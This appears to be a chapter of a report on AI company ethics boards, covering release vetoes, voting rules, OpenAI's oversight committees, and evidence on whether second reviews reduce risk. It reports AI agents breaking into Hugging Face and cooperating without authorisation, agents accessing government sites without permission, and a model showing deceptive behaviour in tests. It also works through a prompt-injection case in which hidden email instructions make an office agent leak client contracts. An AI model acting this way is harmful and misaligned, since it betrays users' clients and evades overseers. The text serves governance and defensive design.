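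A second problem may have occurred higher up. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced this part of the report and called for new management. The newspaper had seen the messages, but the workers spoke anonymously. If the account is accurate, the warning reached top executives and went no further, which is how reporting through the chief executive can fail.

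The public does not know when the directors first heard about any of this. OpenAI states that executives received regular updates during its response, and that the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the remedies, but it does not say when the directors were first briefed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the directors ignored a warning or never received one, and the difference could matter a great deal under Caremark.

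OpenAI is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can pause a test. Unauthorised cooperation between agents is one of the triggers. These sensible changes address the failures in May and June quite directly. But in describing them, OpenAI does not say when the directors must be told, so a warning like the one executives reportedly dismissed could still fail to reach the board.

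By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should examine management's decisions and the environment in which the agents worked, and that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from both. An ethics board's incident reports should focus on the same two things. Reporting that the on-call engineer let the test continue and had no written rule to follow gives directors something to decide, which reporting only that "the agent escaped" does not.

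Staff also have to feel safe using the direct route. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three then wrote directly to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, warning that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Whatever the reasons for the firings, members of an ethics board, unlike those three, still have jobs to lose when they write to the directors. The board's charter should therefore state that the company will not punish anyone for an honest report to the directors.

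### A one-page report on the office agent

The directors may have ten minutes for the office agent. One page is enough if it starts with the decision they have to make. Suppose the red team's retest went fairly well but uncovered a new variant of the attack:

> The ethics board is sending this report to the risk committee and the chief executive at the same time, on Friday of week five. We ask you to decide whether the office agent should go on sale next Friday as planned, and to answer in writing by noon on Wednesday. A stranger can still steal a client's contract by sending a user an email with hidden instructions. The agent now asks the user before it sends a file to a new address, which stopped the original attack in all 50 retests. But in 2 of 50 attempts at a variant, with the safety filter on, the agent copied the contract into the text of a message instead. If this works 4% of the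 time and strangers send 50 such emails in the first year, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. With so few tests, the true success rate could be as low as 0.5%, which would still make the chance about 22%. A leak would probably harm 10 to 100 people, mostly clients who never chose to use the agent. We rate this hazard red, and company rules require the team to reduce red hazards before release. The assessment team disagrees, because it expects only one or two such emails in the first year, which would make the hazard yellow. Nobody has good evidence on this number. Five of our seven members recommend waiting until the agent also asks before it sends text to a new address, which the engineers need about two weeks to add. Two members dissent: "We would release on time to 20 customers who know about the weakness. A group that small will attract few attackers, and we would finally learn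 how many of these emails arrive." The red team had two days for the retest and did not try instructions hidden in attachments. Its full report and the chief executive's response will follow by Monday. If you do not reply, the release will go ahead, and we ask you in that case to record in your minutes that you received this report.

The dissenters wrote their own paragraph, because a majority tends to make the other side sound weaker when summarising it. Their proposal also gives the directors a third option besides releasing on time and waiting. The ethics board also included the assessment team's view, because if the directors first heard it as a complaint from the head of product, they might wonder what else the board had left out.

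The ethics board set the deadline for Wednesday because the engineers need two days to prepare either a full release or a limited one. A Friday morning deadline would have made the planned release the only practical choice. In the last paragraph, the board explains what the directors' silence would mean, and its request about the minutes makes the report harder for them to overlook or forget.

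## Delaying or vetoing a release

The office agent's ethics board had no power to postpone the launch, so it had to ask the directors to do it. A company that wants to give its board this power has to decide how long the board can hold up a release, who can overrule it, and what happens when its members cannot agree.

### From advice to a veto

| Power | What happens when the ethics board objects | How it can fail |
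|---|---|---|
| Advice | Management considers the objection and decides | Management can ignore it without saying why |
| Duty to reply | Management must answer in writing before the release | A polite but empty answer satisfies the rule |
| Fixed delay | The release waits for a set time, such as two weeks | Management can sit out the two weeks and change nothing |
| Release gate | Nothing goes out until the ethics board approves it | Harmless updates have to queue too |
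| Veto that the directors can override | The release stops unless the directors vote to allow it | The directors may override every veto out of habit |

If the ethics board does nothing, a release gate keeps the product in the company, while a veto power allows the release to go ahead.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, while releases at Google DeepMind must pass its Launch Review forum. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with a fixed two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model to train future ones. Nobody has to object for the wait to start, so employees avoid an awkward argument.

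Schuett and colleagues think that an ethics board with binding powers would probably reduce risk more, but they expect many companies to oppose one. There are also reasons to hesitate besides protecting management. A product team that fears a veto may tell the board less, which would weaken an internal board's main advantage, its access to information. Members might also stop too many releases, because people will blame them for a leak but rarely for a launch that is a month late.

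For most internal ethics boards, the best compromise is probably the power to delay a release for a fixed period, which the directors can end early. This limits the cost to the company and gives the directors time to hear the board's objection before the product goes on sale. A duty to reply to the board takes so little effort to meet that a company has no good reason to refuse it.

### Why courts rarely help, and what does

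An ethics board made up of employees usually cannot sue if management ignores its veto, because a contract needs at least two parties and the ethics board is normally part of the company. The directors remain responsible for overseeing the company, so the law may also limit how much power it can give the ethics board.

A veto can still have force inside the company. The directors can instruct executives to respect it and can replace an executive who does not. Engineers can set up the release system to block any new version that lacks the ethics board's sign-off. Somebody could remove that check, but they would have to do it deliberately and leave a record.

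Outside pressure also helps. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could publish its decisions, that its members or other staff could threaten to leave, and that shareholders could intervene. All of these work better if the company has announced the board's powers in advance, because outsiders can then see that the company broke a promise.

A large AI developer could go further and write the ethics board's role into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. As Not For Private Gain points out, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a failure to follow its own framework. The state could then sue if the company disregarded the board's role, though the board itself still could not. Lawyers will probably advise against this commitment for that reason.

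### How voting rules favour inaction

Rules about voting look like formalities, but Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum can stop an ethics board from adopting decisions at all. (A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count.)

Five of the seven members of the office agent's ethics board want to wait, and two want a limited release. Suppose one of the five is on holiday, and another has to abstain because helping to build the agent gave them a conflict of interest. The six members present vote three to two for a delay, with one abstention.

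| Votes needed for a delay | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | 3 of 5 | Delay |
| More than half of the members present | 4 of 6 | No delay |
| More than half of all members | 4 of 7 | No delay |
| Two thirds of the votes cast | 4 of 5 | No delay |

Under three of these four rules, the motion fails even though five of the seven members support it. If the ethics board has a veto, the agent then goes on sale. With a release gate, members would instead vote on whether to approve the agent. Only two would vote yes, which is too few under any of the rules, so the agent would wait. A company that makes it hard for the ethics board to act should therefore check whether a release goes ahead when the board doesn't act.

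A high quorum has a similar effect. If each of the seven members has an 80% chance of attending a given meeting, independently of the others, a quorum of four will be present 97% of the time, a quorum of five 85%, and a quorum of six 58%. In practice the figures may be lower, because people tend to be away at the same time, such as in August.

The right to call a meeting also matters, because an ethics board that can meet only when the company asks it to cannot respond to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board can normally meet remotely at two days' notice, but it has to give its members eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, which is longer than the office agent's ethics board had for the entire review.

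One way to correct the bias is to let a minority obtain a short delay and require more votes for a longer one. The office agent's company could adopt this rule:

Any member can call a remote meeting with two days' notice, and members who cannot attend can vote in writing. Four votes or abstentions make a quorum. Three votes delay a release by one week, and a majority of the votes cast delays it by up to four weeks. The ethics board can use each delay once per release, and must state what would end the delay sooner. If the board cannot reach a quorum before the release date, the company postpones the release for up to one week. The directors can end any delay by voting to do so and recording their reasons in the minutes.

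The directors also need a voting rule for overriding the ethics board. For an outside ethics board with a contract, Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors could be required to match the majority the ethics board reached. If five of seven ethics board members (71%) voted for a delay, seven of nine directors would have to vote to end it, since six would be only 67%. An internal ethics board can hardly insist on this rule, but the directors could adopt it voluntarily.

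### What a delay is worth

Suppose the directors decide to wait two weeks so that the engineers can make the agent ask permission before it sends text to a new address. This decision is fairly easy because everyone knows the flaw and how to fix it. One member then proposes four more weeks of review, because the red team never tried hiding instructions in attachments and nobody knows whether such an attack would work.

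The ethics board makes three estimates. It puts the chance that the agent has a serious flaw of this kind at 5%. If there is one, the review has a 40% chance of finding it and fixing it. A flaw that stays in the product would cost $200 million in total, including the losses of users and their clients. The expected harm that the delay avoids is therefore:

0.05 × 0.40 × $200 million = $4 million

The delay is worthwhile if it costs $3 million but not if it costs $5 million. The cost should include what customers lose by getting the agent later, but not sales that merely happen a month later.

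The ethics board can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop looking for flaws. Without such a calculation, it is always tempting to look a little longer. If the four weeks turn up nothing, the chance that the agent has a serious flaw falls from 5% to about 3.1%. Another four weeks would then avoid only about $2.4 million of expected harm and cost $3 million, so the company should release the agent after the first delay.

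The company may see the matter differently, because most of the people who would lose money are not its shareholders. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, but the full cost of the delay:

| | Everyone affected | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Net gain if the delay costs $3 million | $1 million | −$2.6 million |
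| Net gain if the delay costs $5 million | −$1 million | −$4.6 million |

If a delay costs $3 million, waiting is the right choice overall, but a company that considers only its own money will refuse. It would have to bear three quarters of the loss to break even on the delay. Even a $1 million fine for overruling its ethics board would not change its decision. A veto is most useful in this situation, but such a company has the least reason to grant one.

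All these inputs are guesses. The delay would be worth $1.6 million if the chance of a flaw were 2%, and $8 million if it were 10%. But the members can calculate that the delay is worth its $3 million cost if the chance is above 3.75%. Arguing about whether the chance is above or below that threshold is more productive than arguing about whether the company is reckless.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

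OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows what a small, part-time group has done with a formal power to delay releases. It consists of directors, so it is not an ethics board in the sense used here.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board of directors, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

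In October 2025, these powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the company could restructure. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release. When the for-profit company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

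The agreements add legal backing that an internal ethics board lacks, because the nonprofit and the for-profit company are separate legal entities and one can have a contractual right against the other. Two state officials also have an interest in whether OpenAI respects that right.

In 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release. He answered the question under oath on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. The company, he said, had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, though critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony from the transcript and calls it encouraging.

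The testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but much weaker evidence that the power reduces risk, because the public does not know which models were late, by how long, or whether anyone fixed anything in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked for delays that caused the company little trouble. The informal delays may be the more useful lesson for an ethics board, because a group that must finish its review before a release can delay the release by asking a good question, without a formal veto.

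Besides the apparent lack of dedicated staff, Not For Private Gain criticizes how closely the nonprofit and the company overlap. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. O'Brien reported in 2025 that all the committee's members except Kolter sat on both boards. One of those members, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer through its Poe platform. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and by September it had not done so.

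The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests is meant for this kind of conflict, but outsiders cannot see how directors apply it. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the committee's approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It is therefore unclear whether the committee could have stopped the July cyber tests, which involved a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the power to halt releases.

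The critics come from advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral. OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, while defending itself against Musk. But Calvin had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he co-signed the criticism that the committee apparently had no staff.

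### The Deployment Safety Board and claims that OpenAI skipped it

A required review before release doesn't work if people can bypass it. OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Witnesses and lawyers in Musk's lawsuit discussed whether Sam Altman had tried to avoid the board's review.

According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she was testifying under penalty of perjury about a conversation she took part in.

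Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. David Schizer, the expert witness for Musk's side, said that if this was true, directors could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman gave wrong information about the need for a review, but it does not by itself show that the model was released without one.

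Altman gave a general answer when cross-examined about several allegations of dishonesty: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

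Whatever happened in this dispute, a busy executive who hears that the lawyers have approved an exemption will usually believe it. This weakness is easy to correct. The office agent's company should let only the ethics board grant exemptions from its review, in writing, and should require anyone who relies on legal advice to attach it. The engineer who publishes the release would then check for an approval or an exemption, and would stop if there was neither.

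The rule also has to cover updates. The ethics board could spend ten minutes on each minor update to decide whether it needs a full review.

### Delays that management chose itself

In autumn 2026, the two best-known delays came from companies' own executives, which suggests that companies will sometimes wait without being forced to.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Eastern Eye's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Tests Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that safety tests also found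 deceptive behaviour. News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or abandoned it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says only that the company chose not to release it.

OpenAI had released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its staff's doubts. This time it listened to them, and the tests supported their concerns, which made the decision easier. Circumstances had also changed. The break-in at Hugging Face had led to investigations, OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI probably expected to bear much more of the loss if another model misbehaved than the tenth in the office agent example.

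OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Management decides when that condition is met. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

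Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.) The six weeks apply to training, although Johnson describes them as a delay to a release. Anthropic had separately paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

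Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He prefers pauses that end when safeguards are ready to a general limit on computing power, because they reward companies for building the safeguards. An ethics board could likewise delay the office agent until the text-copying attack has failed 300 times in a row, which would put its success rate below about 1%. This would give the engineers a reason to work quickly, which a fixed four-week delay would not.

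Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does work at other companies.

That estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a delay can still make Anthropic's own next model safer if the company uses the time well. An ethics board that delays an office product is in a better position than Anthropic because it is trying to protect only that product's users, and a flaw fixed during the delay stays fixed even if a competitor launches first. The company may still lose customers to competitors, which is one drawback of waiting.

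A delay by management has advantages over one by an ethics board. Executives can act within a day, only the directors can overrule them, and they can stop training as well as a release. But the same executives decide when the delay ends, and their reasons to wait may fade once the investigations are over. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access", which lets them see whether the safeguards have improved. At a smaller company, an ethics board could make this check and have the right to tell the directors if management restarts before it has met its own conditions.

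### Resignation as a last resort

Members of an ethics board can still resign if management overrules them and the directors do nothing. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's outside ethics board did so in June 2022 over the school drones.

When they resigned, the company's critics lost their role inside it. Members can protest this way only once, and the company then chooses who replaces them. Schuett and colleagues consider the old ethics board effectively discontinued. Later that year, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

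Axon's members also gave up fairly little by leaving. The company paid each of them $5,000 a year, plus travel expenses and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and it held only two official meetings a year. An employee can resign from an internal ethics board and keep their job, but this attracts less attention, particularly if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from explaining why.

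The number of resignations at Axon probably mattered, because one member's departure could be put down to a falling-out with the others, but nine out of eleven is hard to explain away. Members of an internal ethics board could therefore agree in advance on what would make them all resign, such as a release that goes ahead during a delay without a vote of the directors. They should tell management about this agreement early, while the threat can still change a decision. The company's rules should also require every resignation letter to go to the directors unedited, so that members who cannot speak publicly can still tell the people with the power to act.

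## Whether a second layer of review lowers risk

An ethics board that reviews a risk assessment is an example of defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Schuett and colleagues think an extra layer is generally desirable for catastrophic risks, since no single measure is reliable enough. They also raise the main objection, which is that other teams may become less careful if they rely on the ethics board. Whether the board makes the company safer depends on how much the board and the other teams each miss, and on how much less careful those teams become.

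### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the assessment team misses 20% of serious hazards and the ethics board misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% of serious hazards (0.20 × 0.50) get past both. The board halves the number of missed hazards even though it is a much worse reviewer than the team.

Independence is a generous assumption, because a hazard that is hard for one group to see is usually hard for the other. If the miss rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between the misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is:

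*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

With a correlation of 0.3, the team and the ethics board both miss 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 16% of hazards. The board still misses half of all hazards, but it now misses 80% of those the team missed, and it can lower risk only by catching those. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest possible with these two miss rates, the board catches nothing the team missed.

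| Situation | Team misses | Ethics board misses, out of those | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethics board | 20% | – | 20% |
| Independent misses | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Independent, but the team slackens | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.3, and the team slackens | 27% | 75% | 20% |
| Sanity checks only | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Sanity checks only, and the team slackens | 22% | 90% | 20% |

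If the ethics board's misses are independent of the team's, the team's miss rate would have to double from 20% to 40% to cancel the benefit of the second review, and somebody would probably notice. If the misses are correlated, a rise to 27% is enough. If the board makes only sanity checks, a rise to about 22% is enough, and no company could detect such a small change.

The table also makes the ethics board look better than it should by comparing it only with having no board. The members could instead spend their hours helping the assessment team. If that extra time would cut the team's own misses from 20% to 15%, it would do more good than an ethics board whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the team's.

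These rates are invented, and the objection can't be settled without real ones. Researchers in other fields have studied how people behave when they know somebody will check their work.

### How backups can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure and described three ways this could happen. Long extracts from the paper appear in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

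The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. Sagan uses aircraft engines as an example and assumes that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, as a fire might. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights, a plane with one engine crashes on 10 flights in 10,000. A plane with two engines crashes on about 8, because the second engine can keep it flying if the first stops, but not if the first catches fire. With three engines, the number rises to about 12 because there are more engines that can catch fire.

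An assessment team and an ethics board can also fail for the same reason, such as relying on the same test summary or supplier's documents. If all the test emails hid their instructions in white text and the members read only the pass rate, neither group would learn that other tricks work.

The second problem is shirking, when people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the error. That is a guess, and the reviewers may instead have missed it because they all trusted the same faulty drawing.

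Finally, people may overcompensate by taking more risks because they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in one of its rockets. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer at first supported a postponement, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, which the cold also affected. Overcompensation is only one explanation of the disaster; other researchers blame pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had gradually come to accept the risk. At the office agent's company, the product team would be overcompensating if it gave the agent access to one more system because "the ethics board will look at it anyway".

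Sagan also put numbers on shirking, and the result depends heavily on one assumption. As Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains, Sagan starts with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn multiplies by 0.85 instead. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the two models give these chances of stopping it:

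| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considered the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ lots of guards and evidently don't think that having six makes them useless. There were no public data to decide between the models, so Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already have to undergo.

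Even in Sagan's pessimistic version, a second guard helps, and the harm begins with the third. This warning is more useful for the office agent than for ethics boards in general, because by week five an assessment team, an ethics board, a red team and an auditor have all reviewed the agent, and each could be relying on the other three.

Later work moderates Sagan's argument without refuting it. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of the three mechanisms. Infiltrators among the guards, the common-mode error in this setting, could make security worse. According to the conference version of the paper, shirking mostly wasted effort and aggravated the infiltration problem, while overcompensation did not backfire by itself but left the system fragile. Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation because real security data are hard to get, and its results depend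 on its inputs and assumptions.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much better data. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can count the errors.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

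A large study at a children's hospital in Sydney suggests why the results are so mixed. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them, in which neither nurse should tell the other what to expect, but only 36 got one. For another 3,296, one nurse gave the other information first, such as the drug's name, which makes it easy for the second nurse to see what they expect. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, but the comparison is imprecise because few doses went unchecked.

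Nurses sometimes asked for a second check on medicines that did not require one. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses of these medicines that were not double-checked. Nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful, but the nurses who asked may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

The Sydney study had too few truly independent checks to test them, but a randomised trial published in March 2026 did. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with planted medication errors. Sometimes one nurse checked the medicines alone, and sometimes both checked them independently.

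| | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found with independent double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

A single check missed about 34% of the errors. Two checks that failed independently would miss about 12% (0.34 × 0.34). Pairs of checks actually missed 22%, so adding a second check achieved roughly half the reduction expected from independent checks.

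The trial also tested the reliance objection. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first and knew that a colleague would check after them. Double-checking brought no significant improvement for these nurses, and for everyone it took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. An assessment team that knows its register will go to an ethics board is in the same position as the nurse who checks first.

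*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier experiment with simulated patients, found a similarly modest benefit from double-checking. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses that double-checked caught planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs that did not double-check.

Experts disagree about what hospitals should do. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends using double checks selectively. Selective use matters because nurses skip or rush checks when they are busy, when no colleague is free, or when the risk seems low, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). The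 researchers add that a record of a second check does not prove that anyone checked independently or paid attention.

An ethics board's work is probably harder than checking a medicine. A nurse can compare a dose with the prescription in minutes, but the board has no known correct figure for the likelihood that strangers will attack an office agent. Still, a group with weeks to think might find things that a nurse on a medication round would not.

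### Research ethics committees

Committees that review medical research on people are a closer match to an AI ethics board. They read plans before work starts, judge risks to third parties and can demand changes. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, and most research institutions have one. They have existed for decades, but it is still unclear whether they protect people.

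Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of American research on institutional review boards, *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found no published study that evaluated the boards' effectiveness. The studies mostly described how long reviews took and how much boards differed. Boards at different hospitals reached different decisions about the same study. Some differences may reflect local conditions, but they also suggest that a decision depends partly on who reviews the study.

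Relias Media's *Consortium Pushes for Evidence-Based Research Oversight* reported that, according to a consortium formed to improve research oversight, valid and reliable measures of its effectiveness were still lacking. Abdirisak observes in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* that research ethics boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to others. The boards may still be useful, but their benefit is hard to measure because it would consist mostly of injuries that never happened, and hardly anyone runs comparable research without a review.

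An AI company could get slightly better evidence of whether its ethics board lowers risk by recording what the board changed. Suppose the board's review led the company to make its office agent ask users before sending a file to a new address. If the company then found in its logs that users refused 30 suspicious requests in the first year, it would have at least a rough count of leaks avoided.

### Studies inside technology companies

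Research on ethics work at technology companies has grown quickly, but it mostly records what employees say about that work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews whether staff feel ignored, but not how many people a product would have harmed without the staff's work.

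The trend in the review is encouraging. In early studies, an employee might discover a bias by chance and test for it without support. Since 2023, more companies have had specialised staff and regular procedures, and some even count good documentation of model tests towards employees' performance targets. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI programme, but they also report many problems. In finance, healthcare and human resources, companies often formally required fairness tests without assigning anyone who knew how to do them, which is close to the "sanity checks only" row of the table.

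An ethics board made up of employees may miss the same things as the assessment team. A survey covered by the review found that people who build AI were more inclined than the American public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public gave more weight to safety and privacy. Reviewers from the same company probably share such priorities, which raises the correlation between what the board misses and what the assessment team misses.

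*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can strip ethics reviews of their influence while leaving them formally in place. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression". It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, because the reviewers may be sincere and the process may once have worked. The reviews lose influence as release cycles get shorter, responsibility spreads across legal, policy and engineering teams, and reviewers can no longer get an objection to someone who can act on it.

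This fits the events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when warnings reached separate teams and nobody put them together. But Frimpong's evidence is weaker than the argument. The study uses public documents, which contain little about objections that succeeded quietly. All four companies also face intense competition, and without a comparable company under less pressure, the study cannot show that competition was the cause.

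None of these company studies provides evidence nearly as strong as the nurses' trial, and none measures harm avoided. Any conclusion about whether an ethics board lowers risk at an AI company therefore still rests on inference. The evidence is most useful for identifying the conditions under which a board is likely to help.

### What an ethics board needs to make a difference

Board members should do some of their own work before they read the assessment team's. In Sydney, the first nurse compromised most second checks by telling the second nurse what to expect. A risk register has the same effect on members who read it first. Two or three members of the office agent's ethics board could spend an hour listing hazards before anyone opens the register, and all seven could write down their own likelihood estimates before seeing the team's. They also need information that has not come through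 the team, such as raw test records, customer complaints about similar products, and a conversation with the people who answer those complaints.

The company can test the ethics board with planted errors, much as it can test a red team. It could remove five known hazards from the board's copy of the risk register and count how many the members find. The result would overstate how well the board finds hazards the risk assessment team missed, because the team had already found these five, and the ones it missed are likely to be harder to find.

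Time is easier to estimate. The office agent would need roughly 20 hours for the taxonomy, 28 for ratings, 21 for the safety filter, 40 for the red team, 30 for the audit, and 42 for meetings and the report to the directors. The total is 181 hours, a little over four hours a week for each of seven members over six weeks. Some ethics boards expect one or two hours a week from each member, which would provide at most 84 hours, less than half the total. Schuett and colleagues note that qualified people rarely have much time to spare, so a company may have to release members from part of their normal jobs or give them an assistant. With only 84 hours, the office agent's ethics board should take on just two or three of these tasks.

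Experience seems to matter as much as time, since only the experienced nurses gained from a second check. Schuett and colleagues expect most ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. The office agent's ethics board should include at least one security engineer who did not work on the product, and someone senior enough to contradict the head of product. Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and junior employees would probably be at least as hesitant to question a release date.

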